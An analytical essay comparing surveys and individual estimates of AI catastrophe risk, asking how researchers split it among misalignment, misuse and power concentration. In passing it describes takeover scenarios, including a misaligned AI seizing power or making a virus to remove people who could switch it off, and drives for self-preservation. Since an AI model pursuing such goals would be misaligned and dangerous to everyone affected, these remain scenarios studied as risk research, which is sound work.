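The high ranking of false information is the result that recurs most clearly in other surveys. It led the Pew and UCL lists, and when researchers in the UCL survey answered in their own words, only two broad categories of harmful use ranked above it. But Pew's list contains no catastrophes, and the leading harms on the UCL list are also everyday ones. The two surveys therefore confirm that researchers rank false information above problems such as biased decisions and cybercrime, but they don't show whether researchers rank it above an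 engineered virus. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the MIT Delphi panel was concerned that false information could reshape business and society even without a catastrophe.

When researchers name a single risk, they also choose misuse more often than misalignment, both in the UCL answers and in the Cybernews poll. Similarly, the two wrong-goals scenarios in the ESPAI rank below those about authoritarian control and dangerous groups. The size of the lead is much less certain, because "misuse" covers everything from fake news to biological weapons, and more people will choose it than a narrower option.

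How high jobs rank among concerns depends heavily on how the question is asked. Jobs came last of the seven concerns listed for Pew's experts, but fourth of 51 categories when researchers in the UCL survey answered in their own words. A minority who worry about jobs above all else can produce both results, because a list measures how many people share a concern, while an open question measures how many put it first.

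Authoritarian control's place in the ranking is the least tested, because none of the other surveys of researchers offered it as a separate option. Its 73% therefore can't be checked against their results.

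## How AI safety researchers divide the risk

When researchers divide AI risk among its causes, assigning a larger share to misaligned systems leaves less for misuse by terrorists or dictators. Researchers who instead rate their concern about each scenario can rate all of them highly.

Few people have asked AI safety researchers how they divide the risk among scenarios. In May 2023, AI Impacts knew of six surveys of AI experts on the risks of advanced AI but only two of safety and governance experts, according to the copy of its list in Longterm Wiki's *Surveys of AI Risk Experts*. The most detailed breakdown dates from August 2020. Most of the more recent figures either cover a single cause or show where people want more effort.

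Safety researchers are also a self-selected group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risks and alignment. People who share that scepticism are unlikely to become safety researchers.

### Absolute probabilities and conditional shares

A researcher can state an allocation in two ways. An absolute probability is the chance that a particular cause will produce a catastrophe. A conditional share is the chance that this cause is to blame, supposing that AI has already produced a catastrophe. The total probability of an AI catastrophe connects the two:

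absolute probability = conditional share × total probability

The table applies this to two invented researchers who divide the risk into the same shares, but one puts the total at 20% and the other at 2%.

| Cause | Share, both researchers | Absolute, if the total is 20% | Absolute, if the total is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Power concentration | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
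| Misuse | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |

The researchers divide the risk identically, but their estimates of the total differ by a factor of ten, which a survey that measured only shares would not show. Converting a scenario's probability into a share of the risk also requires the total. A 10% chance of catastrophe from misalignment is half the risk if the total is 20%, but about nine tenths of it if the total is 11%.

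Multiplying a group's average total risk by the average share it assigns to a scenario can misstate the group's average probability for that scenario. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 40% and gives misalignment an 80% share, while another puts the total at 4% and gives misalignment a 20% share. Their probabilities for misalignment are 32% and 0.8%, which average 16.4%. Multiplying the average total (22%) by the average share (50%) gives only 11%, because the researcher with the higher total also gives misalignment a larger share.

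Shares add up to 100% only if every catastrophe has exactly one cause, often defined as the one that happens first. If an engineered virus wipes out humanity in 2035, no AI system can take over in 2045. A researcher who becomes more worried about viruses should therefore lower the share for AI takeover, even if they think AI systems are as hard to control as before.

### Estimates and priorities in 2025 and 2026

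In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, polled the people due to attend. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The question wasn't limited to disasters involving AI, and the organisers didn't ask respondents to divide the probability among causes.

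Respondents rated whether each risk should get more or less of the community's resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards less.

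These scores don't show how respondents divide the risk, because a smaller risk can merit more additional work if few people are working on it. Suppose misalignment makes up 50% of the risk and has 80 researchers working on it, while power concentration makes up 25% and has five. That is about 0.6 percentage points of risk per researcher for misalignment and five for power concentration, so the next researcher might well do more good on power concentration, although it is only half as dangerous. One respondent said they had answered mainly according to which problems were neglected. Another wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it.

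A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, recommended memos that argued for work on human takeover, and then reported the result as agreement among leaders. The organisers accepted that they had selected the guests but replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. If so, the memos can't explain much of the enthusiasm for that work, but the choice of guests still could.

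Researchers who study AI-enabled coups defend the shift in priorities by comparing two scenarios. In one, a misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself. In the other, a small group seizes power using a superhuman AI it controls. Anyone who believes that an AI system could overthrow a government should take both scenarios seriously. But the comparison doesn't establish how to divide the risk between them, because misalignment could be much more or much less likely than a group of people willing and able to stage a coup.

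Some recent estimates cover only takeover by AI. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, with no human group controlling them. That excludes a dictator who conquers the world with obedient AI. If Shlegeris uses the same definition, his 35% leaves out misuse and most power concentration, and takeover's share of the total AI risk can't be calculated without his estimates for those.

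Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, in expectation, and that it would have around a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Shlegeris says he mostly agrees. With a 35% chance of takeover, that implies roughly a 9% chance of extinction from takeover (0.35 × 0.25), although the extinction could come long afterward.

A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave estimates for both misalignment and other causes. He isn't a safety researcher, but he shows his calculation. He thinks there is a 90% chance that people build superintelligent AI, and a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to align it. If it does fail, he gives a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that near-disasters don't persuade people to shut the AI down, and an 80% chance that it is capable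 of killing or disempowering everyone:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment through causes other than misalignment at about 8%, so misalignment makes up only about a quarter of his total. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which leaves almost no probability for other causes, however dangerous they think terrorists or dictators are.

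### The survey of five catastrophe scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report the most complete breakdown of the risk by a group of safety researchers. In August 2020, they invited 135 people from leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 (56%) responded. The organisations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

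Respondents were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". Each answer is therefore a share of the total risk. An existential catastrophe means premature extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a future in which everyone survives can still be one.

| Scenario | What happens |
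|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future |
| Pursuit of the wrong measures | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence |
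| War | AI makes a war between humans possible or worse, and people's deliberate actions in it cause the catastrophe |
| Misuse | One or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside such a war |

The scenario names partly come from earlier writing on AI risk. "Superintelligence" is the title of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the next two scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. All three involve misalignment but differ greatly in speed. In the first, one system takes control quickly, while in the third, society slowly gets better at reaching targets that nobody really wanted.

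The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". The mean share was between 15% and 18% for each of the five, and 25% for "other scenarios".

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though these medians are similar. Of the respondents, 89% gave at least two scenarios a share of 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios a share that low. For every scenario, at least one respondent thought it was at least 70% likely to be the cause. Half of the answers for superintelligence were between 5% and 20%, and other scenarios had even wider ranges.

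Clarke and colleagues also measured disagreement by the average distance between individual answers and the mean, which came to between 9 and 18 percentage points. For comparison, they imagined six equal camps, each of them certain of a different option. The mean share for every option would then be one sixth, or 16.7%, and the average distance would be

(1/6) × 83.3 + (5/6) × 16.7 ≈ 28 points

The actual disagreement was thus between a third and two thirds of what complete polarisation would produce. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be of a fair die's odds).

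#### How much of the risk was misalignment?

Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's shares for the three misalignment scenarios, and the median total was 50%. Adding the three published medians would give at most 37.5%, which is too low because respondents favoured different scenarios. For example, if three researchers each put 60% on a different misalignment scenario and nothing on the other two, the median for each scenario is zero, even though all three attribute 60% of the risk to misalignment.

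The other half includes war and misuse, whose mean shares add up to between 30% and 36%, so researchers attributed roughly a third of the risk to deliberate human action. Misuse outside war accounts for only about half of that third. Much of the remainder is in "other scenarios", which respondents could fill with anything, including further kinds of misalignment. Some respondents described their scenarios in comments, but most of these scenarios had never been published.

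The survey had no separate option for power concentration. A respondent who feared a permanent dictatorship could count it as misuse if they blamed the ruler's intentions, or as "other" if they imagined society drifting into it. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the risk safety researchers attributed to power concentration, and a small share for misuse doesn't mean they dismissed that danger.

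The definition of an AI catastrophe was also unusually broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this technically included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI, if built, would have prevented. The organisers had intended to include such cases, but conceded that they should have said so and that respondents may not have realised it. Respondents who did realise it could have assigned a large share of the risk to war or "other" because of catastrophes that would happen without advanced AI.

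The organisers asked people to give estimates only for scenarios they had thought about for at least an hour. This probably improved the answers, but it also means that each scenario's mean can come from a different set of people. That may be why the published means add up to slightly more than 100%.

By 2020, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may not have come to doubt that AI could improve very quickly, and may instead have decided that something else would go wrong first. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it is good evidence of how divided safety researchers were in 2020 but poor evidence of how they would divide the risk now.

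Respondents also estimated the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean was 23% and the median 10% for a catastrophe at any time, and 12% and 5% for one in the next fifty years. A respondent who gave the median estimate for any time and attributed the median share of it to misalignment would put the absolute probability of a catastrophe from misalignment at 5% (0.1 × 0.5), but there may have been no such respondent.

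### Bensinger's survey of technical failures

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The mean answer was about 30% and the median was 20%. He also asked how likely this outcome was because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The mean answer to that question was about 40% and the median was 30%.

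Both figures are absolute probabilities. A disaster caused by a misaligned system that better research would have fixed counts towards both, so adding them would count many disasters twice. The second can be higher because developers might ignore good research. One respondent gave 26% for too little research and 66% for systems not doing as intended. The respondent explained that developers might apply a solution badly, competition might discourage them from using it, or there might be no solution.

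Bensinger's results are little help in estimating the risk from misuse. The second question excludes a disaster in which terrorists ask an AI system for a deadly virus and get it. The first could include it, if better technical research would have made the system refuse. At least one respondent included technically solvable problems other than alignment. Another considered nuclear war and resistance to authoritarianism, and found it hard to say how much of that a huge research effort could prevent.

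Misalignment's share of the total risk can't be calculated either, because each researcher's estimate of the total is unknown. A researcher who answered 30% to the second question might have thought misalignment was the only way AI could ruin the future, making its share 100%, or might have put the total risk at 60%, making its share half.

The mean estimate for misalignment in Bensinger's survey was 40%, but the mean for AI catastrophe of any kind in the survey by Clarke and colleagues was 23%. The narrower category got the higher figure, as it did in AI Impacts' extinction questions, so either the respondents or the questions must have differed between the two surveys.

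The gap is partly due to MIRI staff. They made up five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. In the other survey, one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. But Bensinger's mean is still about 28% without MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation.

The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger let people enter any probability, while the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which can make low answers seem normal. People may also find an "existential catastrophe" harder to imagine than a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, even though both phrases were meant to cover much the same outcomes. Multiplying shares from one survey by probabilities from the other would therefore be a mistake.

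Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy research, only 11 (58%) gave it more than 10%. He reported that his prediction was wrong and suggested that opinion might have shifted since he first made it in 2017. Even among people who work on AI risk, a substantial minority thought a disaster from too little technical research was fairly unlikely.

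### Christiano's and Ord's estimates

In 2023, Christiano published one of the clearest individual breakdowns of the risk, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. He estimated the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The last column of the table shows each of his probabilities as a share of the total.

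| Outcome | Absolute probability | Share of the total, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 48% |
| Most humans die without a takeover, for example through war or terrorism | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | 33% |
| All three | 46% | 100% |

The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build later. The last category, which is separate from takeover, includes a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and "driving ourselves crazy". Takeover accounts for less than half of the total risk he describes.

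The shares change if catastrophe means mass death. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within the ten years, 11 points from takeover and nine from other causes. Takeover then makes up 55% of the risk instead of 48%, and dystopias no longer count. He thought that in about half of takeovers, most people would survive the first ten years.

Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% estimate was related to his day job. A difference like the one between 48% and 55% can show how a definition affects the shares, but it is far smaller than his uncertainty.

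In *The Precipice* (2020), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated existential risks of all kinds as absolute probabilities over the next hundred years. His estimates, as listed by New Space Economy, include 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His overall figure is 1 in 6.

Unaligned AI makes up 60% of Ord's total, and engineered pandemics make up 20%. These are shares of all existential risk, not of AI risk, because he doesn't say how many of the pandemics would involve AI. Even if AI were involved in the entire 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, unaligned AI would make up three quarters of the two risks combined (10% out of 13.3%). His estimates therefore imply that misalignment is a much larger risk than AI-designed viruses.

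The size of the gap between unaligned AI and engineered pandemics is less certain. Toby Ord's estimates for the two differ by a factor of three, which is less than one order of magnitude, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". It is also unclear whether he meant "unaligned AI" to include some deliberate misuse of very powerful systems.

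### Where a virus and a dictatorship would count

Much of the apparent disagreement between these allocations comes from people sorting the same disasters into different categories. The table shows where two of these disasters would probably fall in each allocation: terrorists wiping out humanity with a virus they designed using AI, and an authoritarian regime staying in power permanently because of AI.

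| Estimate | Virus | Authoritarian regime |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 summit, chance of extinction or disempowerment | counts | unclear, because the rulers are human |
| Greenblatt's definition of takeover | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| Clarke and colleagues | misuse, or war if the attack is part of one | misuse or "other scenarios" |
| Bensinger, systems not doing as intended | doesn't count | doesn't count |
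| Bensinger, too little technical research | counts if research could have prevented it | counts if research could have prevented it |
| Christiano | deaths without a takeover (9%) | other ways of ruining the future (15%) |
| Ord | probably engineered pandemics (1 in 30) | none of the four risks listed above |

The regime is harder to match to safety researchers' categories than the virus. Christiano mentions a permanent dystopia as only one example within his 15%, so a dictatorship could account for anywhere from almost none to a third of his total. The summit's question about probability is ambiguous in the same way as AI Impacts' question about extinction-level outcomes.

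The same virus can add to either the misuse share or the misalignment share, depending on whether releasing it was a person's goal or the AI's. If a misaligned system made a virus to get rid of the people who could switch it off, Greenblatt and Christiano would count that as a takeover, Bensinger would count it as a system not doing what its deployers intended, and Clarke and colleagues would have counted it under one of their misalignment scenarios.

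## Comparing the concern ranking with safety researchers' allocations

Safety researchers usually divide AI risk by cause, while the eleven ESPAI scenarios mix causes with harms. For example, "AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools" describes misuse, which is a cause, but doesn't specify how much harm results. The scenario in which people struggle to find meaning describes a harm that involves neither misuse nor a system built with the wrong goals. Comparing the scenarios with an allocation therefore requires deciding which cause each one belongs to and whether it describes a catastrophe.

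The table answers both, in the 2023 order of "extreme" answers. "Possible" means that the description allows a catastrophe but doesn't require one.

| Scenario | Cause | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| False information | misuse, or none if nobody means to deceive | no |
| Opinion manipulation | misuse, misalignment or power concentration | no |
| Authoritarian control | misuse and power concentration | possible |
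| Inequality | none, or power concentration if extreme | no |
| Dangerous groups make powerful tools | misuse | possible |
| Biased systems | none, or misalignment in a broad sense | no |
| Wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe | misalignment | yes |
| Less contact between people | none | no |
| Economic powerlessness | none, or power concentration if a few people end up in charge | possible |
| Wrong goals reduce the human role in decisions | misalignment | possible |
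| Loss of meaning | none | no |

Only the dangerous groups scenario and the two about wrong goals fit a single cause without further assumptions. Authoritarian control fits two causes, and opinion manipulation could fit any of the three causes. Loss of meaning and less contact between people fit none. Which cause the other four fit depends on how a respondent pictures them. For example, a hiring system that has learned to discriminate counts as misalignment under a broad definition, because its developers did not intend it to discriminate. But no safety researcher's allocation would include it unless it led to a catastrophe.

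Six of the eleven scenarios describe harms short of catastrophe, including the two at the top.

### The two orders side by side

The next table lists the highest-rated scenario in each category beside the allocation that Clarke and colleagues collected from safety and governance researchers in 2020. The columns measure different things, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Category | Machine learning authors, "substantial" or "extreme" concern | Safety researchers, share of existential risk |
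|---|---|---|
| Harms short of catastrophe | 86% (false information) | excluded |
| Misuse | 73% (dangerous groups) | about a third, including war |
| Power concentration | 73% (authoritarian control) | no separate option |
| Misalignment | 33–71% in 2023, 46% in 2024 | about half |

The clearest disagreement is about misalignment, which comes last in the concern column and first in the safety researchers' column. The gap narrows if the six scenarios that describe lesser harms are left out, because wrongly set goals rise from seventh place to third when scenarios are ranked by "extreme" answers. They are still behind authoritarian control and dangerous groups.

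The two groups agree more about misuse. Nearly three quarters of the machine learning researchers were seriously concerned about dangerous groups, and the safety researchers attributed a large part of existential risk to people who do harm on purpose. Neither group treats engineered viruses as a minor risk compared with misaligned AI. On power concentration, 73% of the machine learning researchers were concerned about authoritarian control. This is at least compatible with the view of guests at the 2026 summit, who wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, though concern about a risk is different from a preference about resources.

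The safety researchers' ranking also depends on how the scenarios are grouped. The five scenarios in the 2020 survey were almost tied individually, but misalignment ranks first when they are grouped because three of them describe it. The machine learning researchers' top choice, by contrast, is a single scenario that leads by seven points.

### Why ratings can't become shares

A tempting shortcut is to turn the concern ratings into an allocation by dividing each percentage by the sum of them all. If *r* is the percentage for a scenario, its supposed share would be

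share of scenario *i* = *r*ᵢ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)

The six percentages that Grace and colleagues published for 2023 are 86, 79, 73, 73, 71 and 47, which add up to 429. False information and opinion manipulation together would then make up

(86 + 79) / 429 ≈ 38%

of researchers' concern. Now suppose AI Impacts had left opinion manipulation off the list. The sum falls to 350, and false information alone makes up

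86 / 350 ≈ 25%

So the share for information risks drops by about 14 points and the share for every other risk rises, even though no researcher's views have changed.

Splitting a rated scenario into two similar ones nearly doubles its weight, because people who are concerned about one are usually concerned about the other and can say so twice. By contrast, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that information risks are to blame for a catastrophe can split it into 6% for false information and 4% for opinion manipulation, and the total is still 10%.

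The six published figures also omit both scenarios about wrong goals, so the calculation gives misalignment a share of zero. Including all eleven scenarios would fix that and cut the information risks' share to between 24% and 27%, depending on the unpublished figures. But the result would still depend on which eleven scenarios AI Impacts wrote.

An individual's concern ratings can't be converted into shares of risk either. Someone who rates all eleven scenarios "extreme" and someone who rates them all "a little" would both get a share of one eleventh for each scenario, though the first is far more worried. Converting shares into concern ratings is no easier, because a researcher who attributes half of all existential risk to misalignment might put the total risk at 40% and be extremely concerned, or put it at 0.01% and hardly think about it.

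The two kinds of answer can be compared only by how they rank the risks. A person's ratings rank scenarios by how much they concern that person, with many ties, while a person's allocation ranks causes by how likely that person considers them. The rankings differ, and at least four things could explain why.

### Do the two groups believe different things?

Safety researchers may consider misaligned AI more dangerous than other researchers do. Testing this requires putting the same question to both groups, or to people with different amounts of exposure to the subject.

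*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an early poll, conducted by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom between 2012 and 2014, in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7%. Both groups answered the same question, so the wording can't explain the gap. Response bias might explain some of it, because people who found the topic silly may not have replied.

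#### Thinking more about AI risk

The 2023 ESPAI allows a similar comparison within the machine learning community because it asked respondents how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, compared with 34% of those who had thought "a little" or "very little". The pattern reversed for extremely good outcomes, with shares of 41% and 68% respectively.

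The 37-point gap depends on the 71% figure, which can't be right if the article's other figures are. Another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in both groups, but if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median would be above 10% too. The totals don't fit either. The two shares imply that about 1,000 people in these groups answered above 10% (0.71 × 1,113 + 0.34 × 621), but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents answered 10% or more. That would leave fewer than 30 people who answered 10% or more among the other 970 respondents.

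The answers to the extinction questions are a more reliable guide. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. So more thought goes with more worry in this sample, but the difference is probably much smaller than the gap between 71% and 34% suggests.

Grace and colleagues point out that worried people may have chosen to think about the subject, and this selection alone can produce a large gap in concern between people who have read about it and people who haven't. For example, if 40 of 100 researchers are worried, and 60% of the worried and 30% of the others read up on the subject without anyone changing their mind, the readers would be 24 worried people and 18 unworried ones. So 57% of the readers would be worried, compared with 28% (16 of 58) of those who didn't read.

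The same process could affect safety researchers more, since they have made the subject their career. Their greater worry is therefore poor evidence that other researchers would agree with them after studying the question. It also isn't evidence that they are wrong, because people may choose the career after noticing a real danger.

#### Field's survey

Field put the same nine statements to 111 people, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which he ran the project.

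Respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). AGI here meant AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. The table shows the average rating for six of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
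| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' averages are all whole sevenths (11/7 = 1.57, 9/7 = 1.29 and so on), so they probably come from just seven people. With a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the margin of error on an average of seven answers is

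1.96 × 1.2 / √7 ≈ 0.9

The gaps between safety researchers and academics on the first four statements are larger than this, ranging from 1.2 to 1.7 points. On the last two, the gaps are about half a point or less and could easily be due to chance.

This suggests that the groups disagree mostly about how soon advanced AI might arrive and whether people could switch it off, and little about whether it will develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone who expects dangerous AI to be far off and easy to stop has good reason to rank it below a virus or a dictator.

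Seven members of one fellowship can't represent a whole field, but other evidence points the same way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures, much like the two groups in Field's survey. Podcast guests are mostly prominent people with strong opinions, so the study is better evidence of what the arguments are about than of how many researchers hold each view.

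Field also found that people who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to dismiss catastrophic risks. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that capable systems will pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal is. He concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). Worried people are also more likely to have read the research, so even that 5% may not all be an effect of familiarity.

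His experiment is more informative about cause and effect. After rating the statements, participants read one of four randomly chosen passages and rated the statements again. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell and a vivid account of near-future AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards more concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The effect of five minutes of reading is also weak evidence of how years of work on the subject would change someone's opinions.

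Different beliefs are therefore part of the explanation, but the evidence is mostly about how dangerous AI is overall, with little about how that danger is divided among specific risks. Two people can disagree about whether catastrophic risks are overstated and still agree that misalignment makes up half of them. Field also included no statement about terrorists or dictators.

The public ESPAI data could fill some of this gap, because all respondents, including the 1,345 who rated the scenarios, were asked how much they had previously thought about the subject. About 140 of those 1,345 should have answered "a great deal". If this group ranked wrong goals first, the researchers most familiar with the subject would share the safety researchers' order, though this wouldn't show why. If the group ranked false information first, as respondents did overall, familiarity would explain little of the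 difference.

### A catastrophe or any harm at all

In the 2020 safety survey, deepfakes could receive a share of existential risk only if they helped to end or permanently ruin humanity's future, while the concern ratings had no minimum level of harm. Someone can therefore rate false information a greater concern than misalignment and still attribute most existential risk to misalignment without contradicting themselves.

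Severity explains the top of the ESPAI ranking well, but it doesn't explain why dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers rank above wrongly set goals. A catastrophe is possible in all three scenarios but certain only in the one about wrongly set goals, so that scenario would rank first of the three if severity were all that mattered.

The Delphi panel's experts, who were given a definition of catastrophe, put misalignment ahead of false information but a little behind weapons and cyberattacks. Their answers suggest that a common threshold for catastrophe would probably remove the everyday harms from the top of the machine learning authors' list without making misalignment the clear leader.

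### Thirty years or no deadline

The ESPAI scenarios had a thirty-year limit, while the catastrophe in the 2020 safety survey could happen at any time. A time limit raises the ranking of risks that need no great advance in AI. Suppose a researcher gives misuse a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next thirty years and another 1% after that, and gives misalignment 1% in the same period and 4% later. Misuse is then twice as likely within thirty years, but misalignment is more likely overall (5% versus 3%).

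With AI Impacts' hundred-year limit, the mean extinction probability fell from 16.2% to 14.4%. Grace and colleagues give standard deviations of 23 and 22.2 points in their preprint, so the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(23²/1,321 + 22.2²/655) ≈ 2.1

points, slightly more than the fall itself. Taken at face value, the means imply that researchers place almost nine tenths of the risk within a century. They don't show how much falls within thirty years, and nobody has asked the extinction question with that limit.

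The effect of a thirty-year limit must also depend on when people expect very capable AI. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while the safety researchers in it mostly disagreed. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 would place most of the misalignment risk after a 2053 deadline, while someone who expects it in 2030 would place very little of it there. The deadline and the difference in beliefs therefore can't be treated as separate explanations.

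### Lists with different purposes

AI Impacts added the scenarios to cover what Grace and colleagues call "diverse potential risks", and most of them are social problems. Clarke and colleagues wanted to find out which existential risk scenarios researchers considered most likely, so that others could decide which to study further. They chose five that had been most prominent in earlier discussions, and those discussions were mostly about powerful systems with the wrong goals.

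A list can influence an allocation even when respondents are free to choose any numbers. Someone with no opinion might divide 100% equally among the options. The 2020 survey had six, counting "other scenarios", and three of them involved misalignment:

3 × (100% / 6) = 50%

Respondents gave misalignment a median share of 50%, the same share it would get from a person who divided 100% equally among the options on their list. If that person divided 100% equally among AI Impacts' eleven scenarios, the two about wrong goals would get 2/11, or about 18%, so the choice of list alone could change the person's answer by 32 points.

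Of the safety researchers who responded, 77% gave at least one scenario a share of 5% or less, so most were not simply dividing the total equally. But they may still have started from equal shares and adjusted too little. Paul Christiano, who chose his own categories, attributed 48% of the risk to AI takeover, so a large share for misalignment doesn't require this particular list. His figure is one person's estimate, though, and is weak evidence of how much the list affected the other 75.

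Another problem, which Clarke and colleagues acknowledge, is that some of their scenarios overlapped. A war that humans start and misaligned weapons finish could fit two of them, so respondents had to decide where to put it. AI Impacts didn't have this problem, because people can be concerned about two overlapping scenarios without contradiction.

### Two readings of the ranking

People who cite the ESPAI ranking tend to draw one of two opposite conclusions. One is that most AI researchers consider what people do with AI a bigger problem than what AI might do by itself. The scenarios about dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers outrank the ones about wrong goals, and researchers also chose misuse over misalignment when Cybernews asked for the single biggest risk. Respondents ranked the scenario about wrongly set goals seventh even though it contains the word "catastrophe", so the list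 did not hide the worst case from them.

Supporters of this reading can add that researchers have good grounds for the order, because fraudsters and governments already misuse AI, while an AI takeover depends on several things that haven't happened. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the ESPAI and regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He thought such talk distracted from more urgent problems. In Field's survey, one respondent called unethical companies the most pressing current risk, and another thought the main misconception about catastrophic risk was expecting it to come from rogue AI instead of slow damage to society.

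The opposite conclusion is that the ranking provides no information about catastrophic risk, because the question wasn't about it. Ten of the eleven descriptions mention no catastrophe, and "concern" can mean that a problem is common, annoying or in the news. Answers to the same survey's extinction questions support this view. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, finds it contradictory that about half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction while the survey reported only "substantial" or "extreme" concern about matters such as misinformation. It considers a 10% chance of extinction an "extreme" concern in itself. If respondents had used that standard, the scenarios that could lead to extinction should have ranked near the top, so respondents were presumably rating something else.

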